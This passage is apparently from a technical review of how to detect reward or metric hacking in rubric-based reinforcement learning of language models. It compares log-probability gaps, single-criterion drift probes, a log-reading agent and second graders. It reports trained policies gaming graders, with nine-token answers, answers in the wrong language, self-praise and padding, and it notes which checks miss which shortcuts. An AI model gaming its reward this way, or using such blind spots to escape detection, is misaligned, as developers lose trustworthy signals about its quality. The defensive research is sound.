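Revisions must preserve the original requirement, which stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does. This rule also prevents the method from adding a criterion for a quality the original rubric left out. Such a quality affects the reward only if it falls under support, relevance, coherence or concision, or if a multiple-choice question covers it. An answer that is concise and well supported but leaves out an important warning could still earn full marks.

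## Tests for detecting metric hacking

A revised rubric can still give full marks to a poor answer, so a developer also needs to detect when the reward is rising but responses are no longer improving. The training reward alone doesn't show this. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked within 25 steps of the end, even where the reference graders' score had peaked much earlier. Researchers have proposed tests that use the policy's own probabilities, short training runs on single criteria, and an agent that reads training logs. However, much simpler checks would have caught several of the earlier failures sooner.

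### The self-internalisation gap

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade hundreds of responses at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs no grader and instead compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view. A policy that has learned the rubric's criteria should write much the same answer whether or not it sees the rubric.

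1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. The instructions tell it to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood.
2. For each response, average the log-probabilities that the policy assigns to the tokens with the rubric in view. Call this average ℓ_rubric.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same response. Call it ℓ_prompt.
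4. Average the difference over all responses:

Δ = average of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_rubric)

The gap Δ is normally negative, because a response written with the rubric in view is usually less probable without it. Suppose the averages are −0.70 without the rubric and −0.40 with it. The gap is then −0.30, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 26% less likely. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.15, and removing the rubric makes a typical token about 14% less likely.

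In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference graders' score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference graders' peak. With the weak grader, it then levelled off or widened again, while with the strong grader it kept closing until the end.

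The gap and the reference score also peaked close together for larger policies trained on medical prompts with the weak grader. Both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and at step 200 for the 14-billion one. For the 32-billion one, the gap peaked at step 325 and the reference score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the reference score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its best, a small but real improvement over stopping at the highest training reward, which would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. On HealthBench, too, the smallest policy was still close to its best score at step 250. Developers can recognise the peak only after the gap has started to widen, so they have to keep earlier checkpoints to return to.

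The gap could also shrink because the responses written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the two runs with the weak grader. The reference graders' score for these responses stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical prompts when it could see the rubric, about twice the best score reached without the rubric in training with the weak grader.

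Padding can't explain the difference between the graders, because responses grew most under the weak grader, where the gap stopped closing. It may still have some influence, since stock phrases are easy to predict.

A more serious limit is that the test takes the rubric as its standard. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The test can therefore help detect hacking that exploits a lenient grader, but not hacking that exploits a criterion missing from the rubric. It would probably also be of little use for the mathematics rewards, because an instruction to answer correctly doesn't give the policy the answer.

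### Isolated drift

Li and colleagues test the criteria before the main training begins. They need to know which criterion to use as the gate, and they choose it as follows:

1. Train a copy of the original model with GRPO on one criterion alone, for 300 steps.
2. Measure how far this copy, called a probe, has moved from the original model.
3. Repeat this for every other criterion, always starting from the original model.
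4. Make the criterion with the smallest drift the primary one, discard the probes, and train the original model on all the criteria together.

A large drift from the original model's responses is a reason for distrust, because many shortcuts are very rare in those responses. For instance, the original model almost never gives the same short answer to every problem, so a criterion that rewards doing this pulls the model far from its usual responses.

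The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, D(P‖Q) is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over responses y drawn from P. It changes when P and Q trade places. With π₀ for the original model and π_T for the probe, Li and colleagues use the reverse direction, which draws responses from the probe:

drift = D(π_T‖π₀) / (average number of tokens in the probe's responses)

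Suppose training raises the probability of one odd response from one in a million to 5% and makes all other responses proportionally rarer. The forward divergence, D(π₀‖π_T), is an average over samples from the original model, which almost never writes the odd response. It therefore reflects only the 5% drop in the probability of everything else, and comes to 0.05. The reverse divergence, D(π_T‖π₀), is an average over samples from the trained model. The odd response makes up 5% of these samples, each with a log-ratio of ln(0.05/0.000001) = 10.8, and the divergence comes to 0.49. If the response had started at one in a billion, the reverse divergence would be 0.84 and the forward one still 0.05.

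Li and colleagues prove that if new behaviour takes a share ε of the responses and the rest keep their proportions, the forward divergence can't exceed −ln(1 − ε), however strange the behaviour is. The forward divergence is better at detecting what a model has lost. When they simulated a two-peaked distribution losing one peak, the forward divergence was 8.31 and the reverse was 0.69.

The table gives both divergences per token. In each row, one probe trained on correctness and the other on the secondary criterion.

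| Model | Secondary criterion | Reverse, secondary | Reverse, correctness | Forward, secondary | Forward, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Short answer | 3.47 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 0.50 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short answer | 4.18 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
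| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.38 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.038 |

Choosing the primary criterion by reverse divergence gives correctness every time, by a factor of 2.8 to 23. Forward divergence would have given brevity for Qwen3-4B.

The smallest of these margins is less reliable than it looks, because the two correctness probes for Qwen3-4B in mathematics drifted by 1.01 and 0.52 although both trained on the same criterion. The negative-answer probe drifted only 1.4 times as far as the correctness probe with the larger drift.

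Dividing by length also matters a great deal for the brevity criterion. If the brevity probe for Qwen3-4B wrote nine tokens per response and the correctness probe about 310, as in the full training runs, their total divergences would be about 38 and 313. Without the division, brevity would have had the smaller drift and become the gate. Li and colleagues reasonably divide to make responses of different lengths comparable, but the verdict on a length criterion then depends on how the test treats length.

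### Why low drift proves little

In the simplified problem with three actions, a fully trained probe has a drift of −ln p, where p is the original model's probability of choosing the action that the criterion favours. Low drift therefore means that the criterion rewards something the model already does, which may be a bad habit. A grader that favours long lists would cause little drift in a model that already writes them often. Lenient grading of medical rubrics could also pass the test, because ordinary answers often half-meet criteria.

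The rule of smallest drift can select a useless criterion as the gate. If every response meets a criterion, or none does, the probe learns nothing and doesn't drift. Li and colleagues state that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward, and that the method assumes at least one criterion has no rare shortcut.

High drift can also be harmless. In the tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smaller model rarely used the required format before training, so learning it would have meant a large change. A developer should treat high drift as a reason to read the probe's outputs, where a hack such as answering hard problems in nine tokens is easy to recognise.

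Each probe in mathematics processes about 7.5% as much data as the main run, which is practical for two or three criteria. Probes for thirty criteria would together process more than twice as much data as the main run. Many rubric items also apply to only one prompt, so a developer would have to group them by type before training a probe.

### Planted faults with a known start

A detector is hard to judge without knowing when hacking began. Wang and colleagues designed their experimental set-up, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), partly to solve this problem. They reward features such as self-praise with a fixed bonus and log it separately from the rest of the reward, the clean score, to see how much each contributes.

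They place the onset at the first step where two smoothed averages each pass a threshold. One is the average bonus per response, and the other is the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. They try 12 pairs of thresholds, take the most frequent result as the reference onset, and report the earliest and latest results as an interval. Four of the six hacked runs have intervals of 4 to 14 steps. The interval for the layout feature runs from step 301 to step 443, so the onset there depends largely on the choice of thresholds.

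Five of the researchers also rated how visible the feature was in 120 responses, without knowing which training step each came from. All five gave the same rating for 71% of the responses. This agreement supports the claim that people can recognise the features, though raters from outside the project would have been a stronger check.

The detector is a language model agent that reads the training log. It sees the prompts, rubrics, responses, step numbers and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can read responses from any step, count patterns and run its own Python code. In successful searches, it compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, and measures how often it appears at steps in between. It then narrows the search to the steps where the frequency starts to rise.

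The table compares the agent with two alternatives that use the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is Claude Code, a general coding agent with access to the same log. The other is a fixed monitor that reads the reasoning and answers of three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Planted feature | Training prompts | Reference onset | Interval | Agent | Claude Code | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
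| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Layout | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Certain words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | 96 | None |
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | 91 | None |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | 474 | None |

The agent's estimates were 20 steps from the reference onset on average, and four of the six fell within the interval. Claude Code's estimates were 33 steps off on average. The monitor missed every medical run, even when shown the total reward. The agent cost about five cents per run, averaged over four of the runs, which is negligible next to the cost of training.

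These results come from complete logs, so the agent could use later steps to locate when hacking began. They don't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training. The comparison also covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

The agent was better at identifying when hacking began than what caused it. In the medical run with rewarded words, it blamed increasing response length, although the evidence it cited included the rewarded phrase "feel free". With another Qwen model, it attributed the medical self-praise to a fixed template. A developer who relied on these labels to repair the grader could fix the wrong fault.

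A developer would also have to check often, because in five of the six runs the share of responses with the planted feature rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. Layout spread more slowly, probably because it is harder to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

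### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Wang and colleagues took the four features from a published classification of biases in language model judges. Self-praise also appeared without a planted bonus when He and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions. The size of the bonus doesn't seem to matter much, since the features that were less common in good answers still took longer to emerge with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.

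In other ways, the planted faults are easier to detect than natural ones. Each run has a single fault with a constant bonus, and a text search can find most of the features. The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found were spread over thousands of criteria and shared no phrase or layout. They were also common from the first check. A run with errors like these may have no clear onset, so an agent that compares early and late responses would have less evidence.

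The clean score is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it comes from a language model with its own biases. A policy that exploited those biases would appear to improve. CHERRL is a good way to compare detectors under equal conditions, but they would probably do worse on natural faults. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of biases to future work.

### Simpler checks

The training program already computes a score for each criterion, so plotting a separate curve for each one takes little extra work. In Yuan and colleagues' training run on mathematics, these curves would have shown the collapse in accuracy between steps 35 and 40. They would also have revealed the nine-token answers, the negative answers and the loss of correctness on ELI5. However, the developer has to watch the curves throughout training. In the largest model that Li and colleagues trained, the reward for negative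 answers caused a collapse only late in the run.

The curves are less conclusive for translation. Llama's accuracy score fell only slightly, which could be explained by the use of easier Japanese. Reading a few outputs would have revealed the metric hacking, since many were in English. It would also have revealed the programs that print a constant and the medical answers full of placeholder lists.

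Counts of reward profiles, such as the shortcut ratio, help detect metric hacking when there are few criteria. A rubric with 30 pass-or-fail items has more than a billion possible profiles, so the counts are useful only after grouping the items.

None of these tests can detect a lenient grader, because the scores themselves are wrong, but a second, stronger grader can. In the medical run with the weak grader, the second grader's scores would have given reason for suspicion at the first check, when the exploitation rate was already far higher than it ever was under the strong grader. When Yang and colleagues trained their 8B medical model, the second grader's score peaked near step 240. A few more checks, 20 steps apart, would have shown that the decline was not just noise.

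A second grader uses the same rubric, so it missed the failure in the medical run with the strong grader, where both scores rose together. Judges without the rubric caught it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared only the untrained model with the final policy, so their results don't show how early in training the judges' preference would have changed. A small sample can be enough for this check. If judges prefer the untrained model on 78% of prompts, a random sample of 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish that preference from an even split.

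People are slower and more expensive than language models, but they don't necessarily miss the same errors. Anyone can spot an answer in the wrong language, while it takes an expert to catch a plausible but false medical claim. Human reviewers have not yet confirmed the translation and medical failures.

Wang and colleagues suggest that human reviewers search in a similar way to the agent. The reviewer looks for a suspicious pattern, counts how often it appears at widely spaced checkpoints, and then reads more closely where it becomes common. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that a shortcut exists, but not when it began. During development, an agent that compared only those two put the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

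| Case | Earliest check that would probably have worked | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with format and length | Accuracy curve | Between steps 35 and 40 |
| Short answers, negative answers and fast programs | Isolated drift | Before the main training |
| Translation into easy Japanese | Reading outputs | When English text became common |
| Cited answers on ELI5 | Correctness curve | During training, at an unknown step |
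| Medical and science rubrics, weak grader | Second grader | At the first check |
| Medical rubrics, strong grader | Judge without the rubric | By the end of training, perhaps earlier |

### An order of checks by cost

No experiment has tested all these checks on the same run, so the table below, which ranks them by the resources each check requires, and the procedure after it are inferences from separate results.

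| Check | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve for each criterion | Separate logs of the scores | A hard criterion that falls while the total rises | Wrong scores and missing criteria |
| Counts of reward profiles | The same logs and few criteria | Easy points earned by wrong answers | Wrong scores and missing criteria |
| Reading a few responses | Some minutes per check | Crude shortcuts, such as the wrong language | Plausible errors |
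| Agent that reads the log | Saved responses and a capable language model | Recurring phrases and layouts | Probably errors with no common pattern |
| Self-internalisation gap | The policy's probabilities and 3,000 responses per check | The point where a lenient grader stops helping | Missing criteria |
| Second grader | A stronger model and a sample of responses | Lenient grading | Errors shared by both graders and missing criteria |
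| Judge without the rubric | A strong model and paired responses | Faults that no criterion covers | Faults that the judge also overlooks |
| Isolated drift | A short training run per criterion | Criteria with rare, extreme shortcuts | Shortcuts the model already uses, and criteria that never vary |
| Expert review | Specialists and paired responses | Plausible errors that language models accept | Rare faults outside the sample |

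A workable procedure would be:

1. With two or three criteria, train a probe on each before the main run and read its responses. With a long rubric, skip this step.
2. Plot every criterion and the response length at every training step. If the main criterion falls while the total rises, stop and change the rule that combines the scores.
3. Every 25 steps or so, save a checkpoint and read about ten responses. For a rubric, compute the self-internalisation gap as well.
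4. Every 100 steps, or as soon as the gap stops closing, have a second grader mark a sample. If its score stalls while the training reward rises, replace the training grader.
5. At the same points, have a judge without the rubric compare about 50 responses with the untrained model's. If the second grader prefers the new responses and this judge doesn't, look for qualities that the rubric leaves out.
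6. Before release, ask experts to compare whole answers from the chosen checkpoint and the untrained model, without telling them which is which.
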